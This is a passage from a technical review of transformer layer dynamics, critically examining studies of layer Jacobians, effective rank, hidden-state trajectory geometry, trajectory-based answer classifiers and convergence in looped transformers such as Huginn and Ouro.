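*The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix* (2026) proves the same leading term for matrices whose entries are randomly $+1$ or $-1$, so the result does not require normally distributed entries. The result also changes little for a product of two random matrices, for which a formula in *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices* (2017) gives about 72 real eigenvalues. If 98 percent of a trained layer's eigenvalues are complex, about 80 are real, slightly more than in any of these random cases.

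The number of complex eigenvalues also doesn't measure how far they rotate a vector. An eigenvalue of $1+0.01i$ is complex but corresponds to a turn of only about half a degree. Evidence of learned rotation would require comparing the eigenvalues' angles with those of random matrices of similar size and structure.

The low self-alignment of Llama's early layers shows that the directions they amplify differ from the directions in which the amplified change comes out. It is not evidence of rotation, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe these layers as almost pure rotators on this basis. The example matrix has very low self-alignment and two real eigenvalues, and a matrix that rotates vectors within a few planes and stretches those planes most has a self-alignment of 1.

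### Missing tokens and averaged matrices

Fernando and Guitchounts computed these Jacobians on an isolated copy of the layer, passing in each last-token state with no other tokens present. A lone token's attention weight on itself is 1, whatever its query and key. In the running model, the same token might place 90 percent of its attention on a sink, leaving a weight of at most 0.1 for its own value vector. The weight in the isolated layer would then be at least ten times too large. The isolated layer also leaves out how a small change in the token's query would redistribute attention among the earlier tokens.

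Keeping the other tokens and holding their states fixed would have avoided this problem. That method is exact for the last token, because the causal mask prevents a change there from affecting any earlier token. The isolated layer's output also differs from the state that the next layer receives in the running model, so multiplying the Jacobians doesn't give the derivative of any actual forward pass.

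The eigenvalues and self-alignment are computed from the average of the 1,000 Jacobians at each layer, which is a second simplification. An average can differ greatly from every matrix in it. For example, a rotation by 60 degrees and a rotation by −60 degrees average to a matrix that halves every vector without rotating it.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where every matrix has the same steeply decaying singular values, but their average has singular values that are nearly equal to one another. They also computed 768 Jacobians from the middle layer to the last in each of four language models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B. The singular values of the average differed visibly from those of the individual matrices. Their analysis shows that averaging favours directions whose effect is large and consistent across texts.

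The identity term in the Jacobian is the same for every text, so averaging over texts leaves it unchanged but partly cancels the responses specific to each text. This may make the late layers look more symmetric than they are for a typical text. Computing self-alignment for individual Jacobians would show whether it does.

### How many directions reach the output?

To follow a change through the whole stack, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the layer Jacobians and computed the effective rank of the product from its singular values $\sigma_i$:

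$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2}$$

The effective rank is 4,096 if all 4,096 singular values are equal, and it falls close to 1 if one value is far larger than the rest.

In Llama, the effective rank of the Jacobian was 436 for the last layer alone and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. For Gemma's 42 layers together, it was 5.9. In OLMo, the effective rank for the full stack fell from 326 before training to about 42 afterwards. This is a factor of about eight, though Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude.

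The real fall in effective rank in OLMo could be larger than the measured one. To save computation, the paper keeps only the 512 largest singular values after each multiplication, so no product could have an effective rank above 512. A single untrained layer, analysed without this limit, had an effective rank of about 4,006. The limit probably affects the trained value too, since the paper's appendix multiplies the same layers from the other end and gets 55.5 instead of 42.

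The bottleneck need not limit how many independent features a forward pass can carry from the embedding to the output, although Fernando and Guitchounts claim that it does. Effective rank measures how unevenly a matrix stretches its inputs, and uneven stretching need not lose information. A matrix that stretches one direction by a factor of 1,000 and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged has an effective rank of only about 1.06, yet one can recover the input exactly from the output. With a factor of 100, the effective rank is about 20, and the input is still exactly recoverable.

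The count also depends on the definition. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the singular values above a small fraction of the largest one. For Jacobians from one layer to the output scores, it reports 57 in a Llama model and 139 in a Qwen model.

Different texts can make a model sensitive to different directions, so even a strict limit on these directions for one text would not apply to the model as a whole. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) freezes every nonlinear step at the value it takes for a given text, which turns the model into a matrix that reproduces its output for that text. In models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, a few singular vectors were enough to approximate this matrix. Fernando and Guitchounts cite this result as support for the bottleneck, but each text has its own matrix and may need different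 singular vectors.

A direction can also hold information without having much effect on the output. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions an averaged Jacobian amplifies most can account for almost all of the variation in hidden states or almost none of it. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses an averaged Jacobian to help find interpretable features in Gemma-2-2B. It reports that the singular values decay rapidly but notes that the low-gain directions can still carry meaning.

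### Removing the non-normal part

Fernando and Guitchounts next tested whether non-normality causes the bottleneck. A Schur decomposition chooses coordinates in which a matrix has zeros below the diagonal:

$$J=Q(\Lambda+N)Q^{*}$$

Here $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues on the diagonal, $N$ holds the entries above it, and $Q$ changes the coordinates without changing lengths. (They call $N$ the "feedforward" part, but it is unrelated to feed-forward blocks.) The example matrix already has this form, and the only nonzero entry in its $N$ is 10. Setting that entry to zero leaves a matrix that halves every vector, and the effective rank rises from almost exactly 1 to 2.

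They made this change to the mean Jacobian of every layer and multiplied the modified Jacobians together. They also ran two random controls, with four draws per layer. The table gives the effective rank of the full stack.

| Change to every layer | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B, trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 55.5 |
| Remove $N$ | 45.4 | 314 |
| Double $N$ | 2.5 | 12.4 |
| Replace $N$ with random numbers of the same total size | 215.9 | 349.4 |
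| Keep $\Lambda$ and $N$, but choose $Q$ at random | 16.5 | 305.3 |

Gemma behaved like Llama. Removing $N$ raised the effective rank from 5.9 to 39.3. In the untrained OLMo, changing $N$ had little effect.

Some of the increase follows from removing $N$. A matrix's largest singular value is at least as large as its largest eigenvalue magnitude, and its smallest singular value is no larger than its smallest eigenvalue magnitude. In a normal matrix, the singular values equal the eigenvalue magnitudes, so removing $N$ narrows the range of stretching in each layer. This very likely makes the product more even as well.

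Replacing $N$ with random numbers of the same size raises the effective rank far above 7.1, so the bottleneck depends on how $N$ is arranged and not just on how large it is. Choosing $Q$ at random leaves every eigenvalue and singular value of each layer unchanged and destroys only the match between layers. In Llama, the effective rank then stays low at 16.5, so uneven stretching within each layer produces most of the bottleneck. In OLMo, it rises to 305, almost as high as when $N$ is removed, so the bottleneck there must depend on different layers amplifying related directions.

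In Llama, a strong bottleneck remains without $N$, since 45 is far below the 512 that the calculation allows. The eigenvalues and the way the layers fit together must therefore contribute too. Fernando and Guitchounts ran the whole test on a chain of matrices. They did not alter the weights of a running model or measure its predictions, so the test cannot show that the model needs its non-normality to process text.

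### Why large stretches do not simply multiply

OLMo's layers may amplify related directions, but Fernando and Guitchounts found little sign that each layer's output feeds straight into the next layer's most sensitive direction. The overlap between a layer's 64 leading output directions and the next layer's 64 leading input directions was at chance in Llama and about twice chance in trained OLMo. Without the identity, OLMo's overlap reached 0.15 in the middle layers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

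Farid found a similar mismatch between layers in trained Pythia models, and it got worse during training. His Jacobians cover all the tokens of a short prompt, so they include effects of attention that a Jacobian for an isolated token misses. In Pythia-160M, the largest stretch of a typical layer, after allowing for growth of the residual stream, rose from a factor of about 1.8 at initialisation to 8.8 at the end of training. In Pythia-70M it rose from about 2 to 10. The increase was not steady, and at step 128 the deepest layers of Pythia-70M stretched less than they had at initialisation.

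The whole stack changed far less. Its largest stretch in Pythia-160M rose from about 220 to 1,050. In Pythia-70M, the corresponding exponent had settled by step 4,000 of 143,000, while the stretches of single layers were still rising when training ended.

Aubry and colleagues studied 38 language models and found what looks like the opposite: the most amplified directions of different layers become more similar during training, including in larger Pythia models. They left the identity out of the Jacobians but kept the whole prompt. They tested whether one layer's leading input and output directions also make another layer's Jacobian nearly diagonal, which would mean that both layers amplify the same input directions and map them to the same output directions.

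The two findings are compatible, as a small example shows. Suppose all 12 layers of a network have the Jacobian

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 10\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

Every layer amplifies $(0,1)$ and adds the result along $(1,0)$, so the layers match perfectly by Aubry and colleagues' test. But no layer amplifies $(1,0)$, so the additions accumulate without compounding. The 12 layers together stretch $(0,1)$ by a factor of about 120, whereas multiplying each layer's largest stretch would give about a trillion. Layers like these would explain how OLMo can have a bottleneck that depends on matching layers while adjacent layers show little overlap. Nobody has tested this explanation, and doing so would require making both measurements on the same Jacobians.

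Among base models, Aubry and colleagues' measure of similarity between layers correlates with benchmark scores ($R^2 = 0.72$). However, the version used here sums the off-diagonal entries without dividing by the size of the matrix. A model whose blocks respond weakly to small changes would therefore seem to have well-matched layers even if the layers' directions were unrelated.

### Which coordinates does a layer amplify?

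Fernando and Guitchounts also asked whether amplification is related to how coordinates of the residual stream vary together. At each layer, they linked every coordinate to the 20 others it correlated with most strongly across the 1,000 passages, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. They scored each coordinate by how evenly its links were spread over the groups. The score is 0 if all the links are to one group and 0.75 if they are split equally among four.

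In the untrained OLMo, coordinates that bridge several groups were amplified no more than other coordinates. They were amplified significantly more at 14 of the 32 layers by step 471,000, and at 24 by the end of training. In Llama, they were amplified significantly more at 16 of 32 layers. In Gemma, they were amplified more at four late layers but less at 13 earlier ones. Bridging coordinates were amplified less where self-alignment was below about 0.1 and more where it was above about 0.5.

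These effects are small. At the end of OLMo's training, the tenth of coordinates that bridge most and the tenth that bridge least differed in amplification by a median of a quarter of a standard deviation. The number of significant layers also depends heavily on the grouping algorithm. With three alternative algorithms, 4, 8 and 12 layers were significant in trained OLMo, and 15, 1 and 3 in Llama. Fernando and Guitchounts regard the pattern as independent of the algorithm, but that seems too strong for Llama.

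Even in the untrained network, the groups captured more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same sizes at all 32 layers. Finding groups in a trained model is therefore not enough to show that the model learned them.

### Linear models that cover more than one point

A Jacobian is accurate only for small changes near one hidden state. Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested the limits of a much smaller linear model. For each prompt, they held the earlier tokens fixed, as the causal mask permits, and kept only 32 directions of the last token's hidden state at each layer. They estimated one direction, which represents a concept such as toxicity, from the average difference between toxic and non-toxic texts. They chose most of the others to cover the directions into which the layers carry a change along the first.

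The reduced model predicts how much adding the concept direction before a given layer will shift the final concept score. In GPT-2 large, its predictions ranked the layers almost perfectly, with rank correlations of at least 0.99 on every task shown. The average correlation was 0.77 for GPT-2 small, 0.81 for GPT-2 medium and 0.995 for GPT-2 large. The agreement also held over a broad range of sizes for the added vector, so the linear description works beyond infinitesimal changes.

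Nettasinghe and Joseph also used the reduced model to work out how to spread a steering intervention across layers, then applied the result to the full GPT-2 large. Adding the same amount at every layer often took two to five times as much energy to reach the same shift in the concept score.

They suggest from this that depth dynamics become more linear as models grow. The evidence is weak, because it comes from three models in one family, all with fewer than a billion parameters. The test also checks predictions of only one number, the concept score. A 32-dimensional model can predict that score well even if thousands of other directions matter for other outputs.

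Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, extend the linear model by using one matrix for all layers and all prompts on a topic. Koopman theory makes a nonlinear system linear by following functions of the state instead of the state itself. For instance, the rule $x\to x^2$ is nonlinear, but for positive $x$ it doubles $\log x$. Kayal and Dashti mostly use the simplest version, where the functions are the state's coordinates, so they find the rank-100 matrix $A$ that best satisfies $h_{\ell+1}\approx Ah_\ell$.

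They fitted such a matrix to Qwen2.5-3B for each of 57 exam subjects, with 100 questions per subject. On average, the prediction missed the next layer's state by 18 percent of that state's length. The share of variance explained, which they define as one minus the squared relative error, was about 0.99 for the interior layers, about zero for the first layer and 0.73 for the last. Six other models from the Qwen and Llama families showed a similar pattern.

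Most of this success comes from the residual connection, which makes consecutive states similar whatever the blocks do. On five subjects, the fitted matrix had an average error of 0.190, compared with 0.245 for predicting no change. By the paper's definition, an error of 0.245 already corresponds to explaining 94 percent of the variance. The matrix predicts better than assuming no change, but the improvement is much smaller than the figure of 0.99 suggests.

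Kayal and Dashti also tried a nonlinear version, whose best error was 0.64, and they conclude that a linear one is sufficient. The comparison is weak because the best nonlinear result came from the narrowest setting they tried, and a narrower one might have done better.

The matrices differ by subject. Kayal and Dashti used the 50 main directions of each matrix as a fingerprint of its subject. When they split the questions in half, the fingerprint from one half matched the same subject's fingerprint from the other half 97 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent by chance. These matches could reflect where each subject's hidden states lie rather than how the layers transform them. Kayal and Dashti did not compare the fingerprints with a simpler measure, such as the average hidden state for each subject.

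A good fit between successive states is also weak evidence about how small changes grow. The function $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(100x)$ never differs from the line $y=x$ by more than 0.01, yet its slope varies between 0 and 2. Similarly, the hidden states of ordinary texts can follow a nearly linear rule from layer to layer while the Jacobians at those states strongly amplify some directions.

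## What shape do paths through the layers have?

Researchers describe the shape of a path through the layers by how far it moves at each layer, how sharply it turns and how many dimensions it fills. In trained models, the paths of different texts run close together, and their steps get longer with depth. Several groups have tried to use these measures to tell right answers from wrong ones. No simple measure of shape does this reliably, and the classifiers that work better use much more than shape.

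### Measuring a path

The step from one layer to the next is $v_\ell = h_{\ell+1}-h_\ell$. Its length is the distance moved, and the turning angle $\theta_\ell$ compares the directions of two successive steps:

$$\cos\theta_\ell=\frac{v_{\ell-1}\cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_{\ell-1}\rVert\,\lVert v_\ell\rVert}$$

Suppose a path visits the points $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(0,3)$. Its steps are $(0,1)$ and $(-1,2)$, with lengths 1 and 2.24. Their inner product is 2, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0.89 and the path turns by 27 degrees. The path has length 3.24, and the straight line between its ends has length 3.16. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) uses the ratio of these two lengths to measure how indirect a path is.

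| States | First step | Second step | Turning angle | Path length / straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 1 | 2.24 | 27° | 1.02 |
| All multiplied by 10 | 10 | 22.4 | 27° | 1.02 |
| Each rescaled to length 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 45° | 1.08 |

Multiplying every state by the same number changes the step lengths but not the angle between steps. Normalising each state separately changes both, so the second step no longer exceeds the first in length and the turn is much sharper. Neither version is always right, because each block takes a normalised state as input but adds its output to the unnormalised one.

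Unless distances between layers are normalised, growth of the residual stream can dominate them. If a state kept its direction and grew by 10 percent per layer, its 31st step would be 17 times as long as its first, although every block would read the same input. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (2024), an early attempt to judge answers from their paths through the layers, divides each layer's change by the total change from input to output. This removes differences in scale between texts, but not the growth from layer to layer.

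Some papers, such as *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), measure the angle between successive states instead of successive steps. In the example, both angles between successive states are 45 degrees. When the residual stream vector is long compared with each step, these angles can be tiny even if every step is at right angles to the last. Researchers also measure turning angles along token paths. For these paths, *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) defines straightening as the decrease in curvature from the first layer to a later one.

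To measure the dimension of a cloud of states, one can count the perpendicular directions needed to cover, say, 95 percent of its variance. Intrinsic dimension instead counts how many numbers it takes to locate a point within the cloud. A circle spans two perpendicular directions but has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The Levina–Bickel estimator works from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ between a point and its $k$ nearest neighbours:

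$$\hat d=\Big[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_k}{r_j}\Big]^{-1}$$

In higher dimensions, most of the neighbours lie almost as far away as the $k$-th one, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large.

### Longer steps, smaller changes of direction

In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) followed the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through Llama 3.1 8B, recording its hidden state before each of the 64 attention and feed-forward blocks. Most coordinates of this state grew in size and kept their sign. The change in state from one block to the next also grew, fastest in the last third of the network, which they describe as acceleration.

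The cosine similarity between neighbouring states also rose with depth. The late layers therefore move the state further but change its direction less, which is expected if the residual stream grows faster than the blocks' outputs. If the states were normalised, the steps between them would get smaller with depth.

Across the 1,000 passages, each coordinate's values correlated above 0.8 with its values one block later, even in the earliest layers. The residual connection alone can explain these high correlations, which Fernando and Guitchounts find surprising because the architecture doesn't single out individual coordinates. If a block adds independent values to a coordinate, with a standard deviation three quarters that of the coordinate's existing values, the correlation is still $1/\sqrt{1+0.75^2}=0.8$.

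They also trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each state to two numbers and then reconstructs it. In two dimensions, the average path curved through the early layers and then straightened. Principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions of greatest variance, also gave a curved path. Early layers seemed to need more of these directions than late ones, but this could be another effect of growth, because the analysis fitted one set of directions to all the layers together and the longest states had the most influence.

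### Loops that the plot creates

Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each coordinate's value against its slope from block to block. The resulting curves made 10.74 full turns on average, compared with about zero when they shuffled the order of the layers. They interpret the turns as unstable periodic orbits.

This kind of plot turns almost any fluctuation into loops. The point moves right when the slope is positive and left when it is negative, so a coordinate that goes up and down must travel clockwise. For example, the repeating values 0, 1, 0, −1 have slopes of 1, 0, −1, 0 and complete a loop every four steps. Irregular fluctuations make messier loops, but even a sequence of independent random numbers turns clockwise on average. Shuffling the points after their slopes are computed breaks the link between slope and movement, so a loop count near zero in the shuffled data would not show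 that the original loops were learned. A better control would compute new slopes from a random sequence.

Principal component analysis can create curves too. In a random walk through a space of very many dimensions, nearly all steps are at right angles to one another. Yet the walk's first two principal components follow $\cos(\pi t)$ and $\cos(2\pi t)$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1, so together they trace a smooth parabola. The second and third components trace a curve that crosses itself. A curved path in a plot of principal components is only interesting if it differs from the curve of a random walk.

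In a further experiment, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the state of a single prompt to various points in the plane of the first two components. After moves at layers 7, 15 and 23, the path tended to return toward its original course, which they take as evidence of self-correction. After moves at layers 0 or 31, it often ended far away. However, each move also replaced everything outside the plane with an average, which erased most of the state's information about the prompt. A return within two dimensions doesn't show that the state recovered in the other 4,094, and Fernando and Guitchounts acknowledge that the model may respond differently to subtler changes.

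### Drift plus noise

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied the statistics of many paths together. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of 50-token chunks and followed the last token of each through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional states. The paths clustered tightly around a common average path.

To find how many dimensions mattered, they kept only the $K$ leading directions of the ensemble after each layer and compared the model's predictions with the original ones. With $K=256$, the predictions diverged from the originals about a tenth as much as predictions for unrelated texts diverge from each other. The leading directions rotate from layer to layer, so the ensemble follows a curved surface of about 256 dimensions within the full space. The figure of 256 depends on how much error one accepts, and may also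 depend on the text, which came from a single book.

They then modelled the path from layer $t$ to layer $t+\tau$ as a linear drift plus noise:

$$x(t+\tau)=U(t+\tau)\,\Sigma(t+\tau)\,\Sigma(t)^{-1}\,U(t)^{\top}x(t)+w$$

The columns of $U(t)$ are the ensemble's main directions at layer $t$, and $\Sigma(t)$ gives its size along each one. The drift expresses a state in the main directions of layer $t$, rescales each coordinate by the growth along its direction, and rotates the result to the main directions of the later layer. The network is deterministic, so the noise $w$ is the part of the later state that this linear map doesn't capture. The noise was close to Gaussian with a mean of zero. Its variance per coordinate was about $0.64\,e^{0.18(t+\tau)}$, which doubles roughly every four layers.

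This model describes the bundle better than it describes individual paths. The drift rescales the starting cloud to match the later cloud's size in every direction. A linear classifier could barely distinguish predicted states from true ones (46 to 61 percent accuracy), but the two clouds would look alike even if the map put individual states in the wrong places. The error also depended only on the destination layer, so predicting layer 20 from layer 16 left about as much error as predicting it from layer 4. If the map tracked individual paths, the shorter prediction should have been much better, because nearby layers have similar states.

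The controls show that training shapes the bundle. In an untrained GPT-2, the paths were straight and nearly parallel, and the errors were far from Gaussian. When Sarfati and colleagues randomised only layers 13 to 24, the paths stopped near the point that layer 12 had reached. Random strings of tokens followed a path close to that of real text, but a linear classifier could separate the two at every layer. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and two small Llama 3.2 models gave similar results, except in the last layer of Mistral and of both Llama 3.2 models. Sarfati and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning caused these exceptions but did not test this.

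### Can shape tell right answers from wrong ones?

In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) tested simple measures of path shape on multiple-choice questions. They appended each candidate answer to its question, ran the text through the model and measured the resulting path. The measures included step length, changes in step length, total length and the cosine between successive steps. They call this cosine "directional curvature", although a high value means a straight path. In Llama 3.1 8B, step length worked best, but it beat the model's own choice of answer on only some datasets. The results for Qwen2.5-14B were even less consistent.

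They then trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM, on the step vectors themselves. It received the steps through all layers at the first token, then at the second, and so on. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it averaged 79.3 percent on eight other datasets. A linear probe, which classifies the state at a single layer, averaged 70.5 percent. The LSTM averaged 73.7 percent when given only the last token's path, and a different network that used the steps without their order averaged 73.2 percent.

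Much of the LSTM's advantage over the probe comes from one score, the 96.9 percent that the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge reached on BoolQ's yes-or-no questions. The LSTM trained on BoolQ itself reached only 85.1 percent. Without BoolQ, the averages would be 76.8 percent for the LSTM and 72.6 for the probe. Using steps instead of states also made less difference than the paper's argument requires. An LSTM that read states did better than the one that read steps after training on ARC-Challenge, about equally well after ARC-Easy, and worse after OpenBookQA.

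The LSTM may be detecting what particular layers write to the residual stream, so its success also does not show that the useful information is in the path's shape. Rotating a whole path would preserve its lengths, angles and dimensions, but it could change the LSTM's classification because the LSTM takes steps in the model's own coordinates as input.

*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) argues that a step's meaning can depend on where it starts. It adds two descriptions of location to the LSTM. The first assigns the answer's final token to one of 128 learned regions, and the second records the directions of the answer's states at six layers. The table shows how often each method picked the correct answer, averaged over three training datasets and eight reasoning tests.

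| Model | Linear probe | Steps only | Steps and location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7 | 66.4 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8 | 68.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.1 | 71.6 | 82.2 |

The steps alone were no better than a plain probe in two of the three models, but adding location helped in all three. Extra capacity cannot explain the gain, because an LSTM four times as wide was still about ten points behind. The added descriptions revealed very little about an answer's wording. Location was most useful in the middle third of the network.

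The steps contain information about location, since they add up to the current state minus the embedding. The gain shows that the LSTM did not use this information well. The same paper tested whether step length matters by giving every step the same length. Average accuracy fell from 64.9 to 53.7 percent after training on ARC-Challenge but hardly changed after training on ARC-Easy.

The scores in the two papers are not directly comparable. For the steps-only LSTM trained and tested on ARC-Challenge, Damirchi and colleagues report 82.2 percent, while the later paper reports 62.2 percent. The later paper counts a question as correct only if the right answer outscores every alternative. If the earlier paper judged each candidate separately, a classifier could score 75 percent on four-choice questions by rejecting every answer. The later method only chooses among supplied answers, so its results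 do not show that it could detect an error in a single answer.

### Do harder tasks bend the path?

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, suggest that curvature reflects the complexity of a task. They ran 150 short prompts through GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The mean turning angle was 0.71 to 0.83 radians for reasoning prompts and 0.27 to 0.31 for small variations in wording, such as "cat" and "a small cat". In untrained networks, the difference was below 0.05 radians.

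That control shows that the difference depends on training, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes it. Single words such as "eagle" and "ferry" require no reasoning, yet their paths turned by 0.49 to 0.54 radians, far more than the paths for the variations on "cat". The prompts also differ in length, and Pandey and colleagues mostly averaged the states of all tokens in a prompt. Massive activations on the first token could dominate that average, to a degree that depends on the prompt's length.

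They also report that the two meanings of an ambiguous word separate with depth, by a factor of about five. This result needs replication because the figure's caption attributes its ratio to "mock data".

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) reports that larger models reorganise some kinds of reasoning and not others. It compares Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using token paths at the last layer while the models write out their reasoning. The number of directions covering 95 percent of the variance fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one for law, and was 501 in both for mathematics. But these counts come from the states at the end of each prompt, before the model has written anything, so they describe the questions more than the reasoning.

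The value 501 also looks like a ceiling, because a program would return it if it kept 500 directions, failed to reach 95 percent and added one. The corresponding counts within single paths, calculated from the reported ratios, are 51 in four of the eight conditions. If both numbers are ceilings, the apparent stability of mathematics is uninformative.

Anderson also finds a cosine of about −0.4 between successive steps in every domain and at both scales, and suggests that attention and feed-forward blocks push in opposite directions. But independent points would give a similar value. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the inner product of $b-a$ and $c-b$ averages $-\sigma^2$ and each step has an average squared length of $2\sigma^2$, so the cosine is about −0.5. The measured paths are slightly smoother than a sequence of independent points.

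Text length also complicates such comparisons. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) finds that the relation between a problem's difficulty and the directness of the token path changes once one corrects for the length of the generated text.

### Does the shape itself matter?

None of these studies shows that the shape of a path causes an answer to be right or wrong. Correct and incorrect candidates are different texts, so their paths would differ even if shape had no effect. Pandey and colleagues describe their findings as observational.

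Another reason to doubt that shape matters in itself is that the scores for the next token depend only on the last token's final state. Two paths that end at the same point give the same scores, however much one of them bends. Intermediate states can still affect later tokens through the stored keys and values.

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) therefore evaluates paths by the loss they lead to instead of their shape. For each layer, it defines the set of states from which the remaining layers still reach a loss below some threshold. The loss stays below the threshold even if a path takes a long detour inside this set, but exceeds it if the path takes a short step outside.

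## Where do representations settle when the same layers are repeated?

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights, and a representation passes through a few dozen layers. A looped transformer applies one block of layers many times. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) notes that repeating a block $L$ times takes about $L$ times the computation but stores only one copy of the weights. Developers hope such models can do more computation on hard problems without more parameters or longer written reasoning.

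In three of four looped language models that researchers have compared, the hidden states almost always settle as the same layers repeat, but in the fourth, Ouro-1.4B, they keep moving. Models whose hidden states settle cope better with more loops than they had in training, but settling alone does not make their answers good.

### Fixed points, cycles and stability

Let $f$ be the change that one loop makes to the hidden states of all tokens. A fixed point is a state $x$ with $f(x)=x$. A cycle is a set of states that the loop visits again and again in the same order. A fixed point or cycle is stable if paths that start close enough to it stay close and approach it. Two rules for a single number show the difference between settling and alternating:

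$$x\to 0.5x+1:\;\; 0,\,1,\,1.5,\,1.75,\ldots\to 2 \qquad\quad x\to 4-x:\;\; 0,\,4,\,0,\,4,\ldots$$

The rules $0.5x+1$ and $4-x$ both have a fixed point at 2. The first halves the distance to 2 at every step, so its fixed point is stable. The second moves $x$ to the other side of 2 at the same distance, so a path from 0 alternates between 0 and 4 forever. Neither its fixed point nor this cycle is stable, because a path from 1 alternates between 1 and 3 and approaches neither.

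The slopes of the rules, 0.5 and −1, determine this behaviour. With many dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the fixed point replace the slope, and the largest of their absolute values is called the spectral radius. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that if the spectral radius is below 1, the influence of the starting state eventually decays exponentially. A non-normal Jacobian can still amplify a small change temporarily, but near a stable fixed point almost the same matrix applies at every loop, so the eigenvalues determine whether the change eventually shrinks.

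Lyapunov exponents also have long-run values when the same layers are repeated. At a stable fixed point, the largest exponent is the logarithm of the spectral radius, or −0.69 for the rule $0.5x+1$. A system with $d$ dimensions has $d$ exponents, which together form its Lyapunov spectrum. A positive exponent on a bounded path is the usual sign of chaos. If all exponents are negative, nearby paths converge on one another, as they do at a stable fixed point or a stable cycle.

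### Which looped models settle?

*Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* (ICML 2026) computed Lyapunov spectra for two models and found that Ouro-1.4B is mildly chaotic, while Huginn-0125 converges in all dimensions. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied the same two models and two others. They ran each for 128 loops on school mathematics problems and measured how far every layer's output was from its value in the last loop.

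| Model | Layers before, in and after the loop | Loops in training | Input added at every loop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 2, 4, 2 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4, 6, 4 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6, 6, 6 | 8 | yes | settles |
| Ouro-1.4B | 0, 24, 0 | 4 | no | keeps moving |

Blayney and colleagues describe the settled models as following a constant cycle, which runs through the layers within one loop. If layers 1 to 4 together return a state $X$ to itself, the state after layer 1, $B_1(X)$, may differ from $X$ but is the same in every loop. Each layer therefore has its own fixed point. Attention weights depend only on the states entering a layer, so each layer's attention pattern also becomes constant.

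The two studies agree about Ouro, although one reports chaos and the other drift. Ouro normalises its states after every loop, so they can't drift to infinity. Distance from the last loop can't distinguish chaos from very slow convergence, but the Lyapunov analysis rules out convergence over the loops it measured. Blayney and colleagues also found that Ouro's change from one loop to the next falls to a low level. Small steps don't prove that the states settle, since steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit.

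In Huginn, the distances measured by Blayney and colleagues show that nearly all tokens reach fixed points. The negative exponents alone could not show this, because they also allow stable cycles from loop to loop. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) had plotted exceptions whose states orbit or slide steadily in one direction, with the same pattern from different random starting states. When Blayney and colleagues classified every token in the test set, about 0.02 percent failed to reach a fixed point. The share rose to 0.14 percent with the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots. These percentages depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but such tokens were rare at every setting they tried.

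Huginn's stored keys and values converge too. In *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the change in keys and values from one loop to the next fell nearly fortyfold over 32 loops. They tested a slightly altered version of Huginn, with a starting state computed from the text instead of a random one.

### Why the input matters at every loop

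The Lyapunov analysis also attributes the stretching to individual sublayers. The logarithm of the stretch along a direction is the sum of the sublayers' contributions, and in both models large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The cancellation is spread over 25 sublayers in Ouro, while in Huginn it occurs between the first block of the loop and the adapter, a matrix that merges the current state with the encoded input.

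A simplified example suggests how near-cancellation can still produce convergence. Suppose two runs have states of length 10 that differ by a vector of length 1. The adapter multiplies both states by 0.24, which leaves them with length 2.4 and a difference of 0.24. If normalisation then restored the length to 10, the difference would return to 1. But the adapter also adds the same input vector to both runs. If that vector has length 2.4 and is at right angles to the states and their difference, the length becomes 3.4. Normalising to 10 then restores the difference to only 0.71. The shared input adds to the states' length but not to their difference, so the runs move closer together with each loop.

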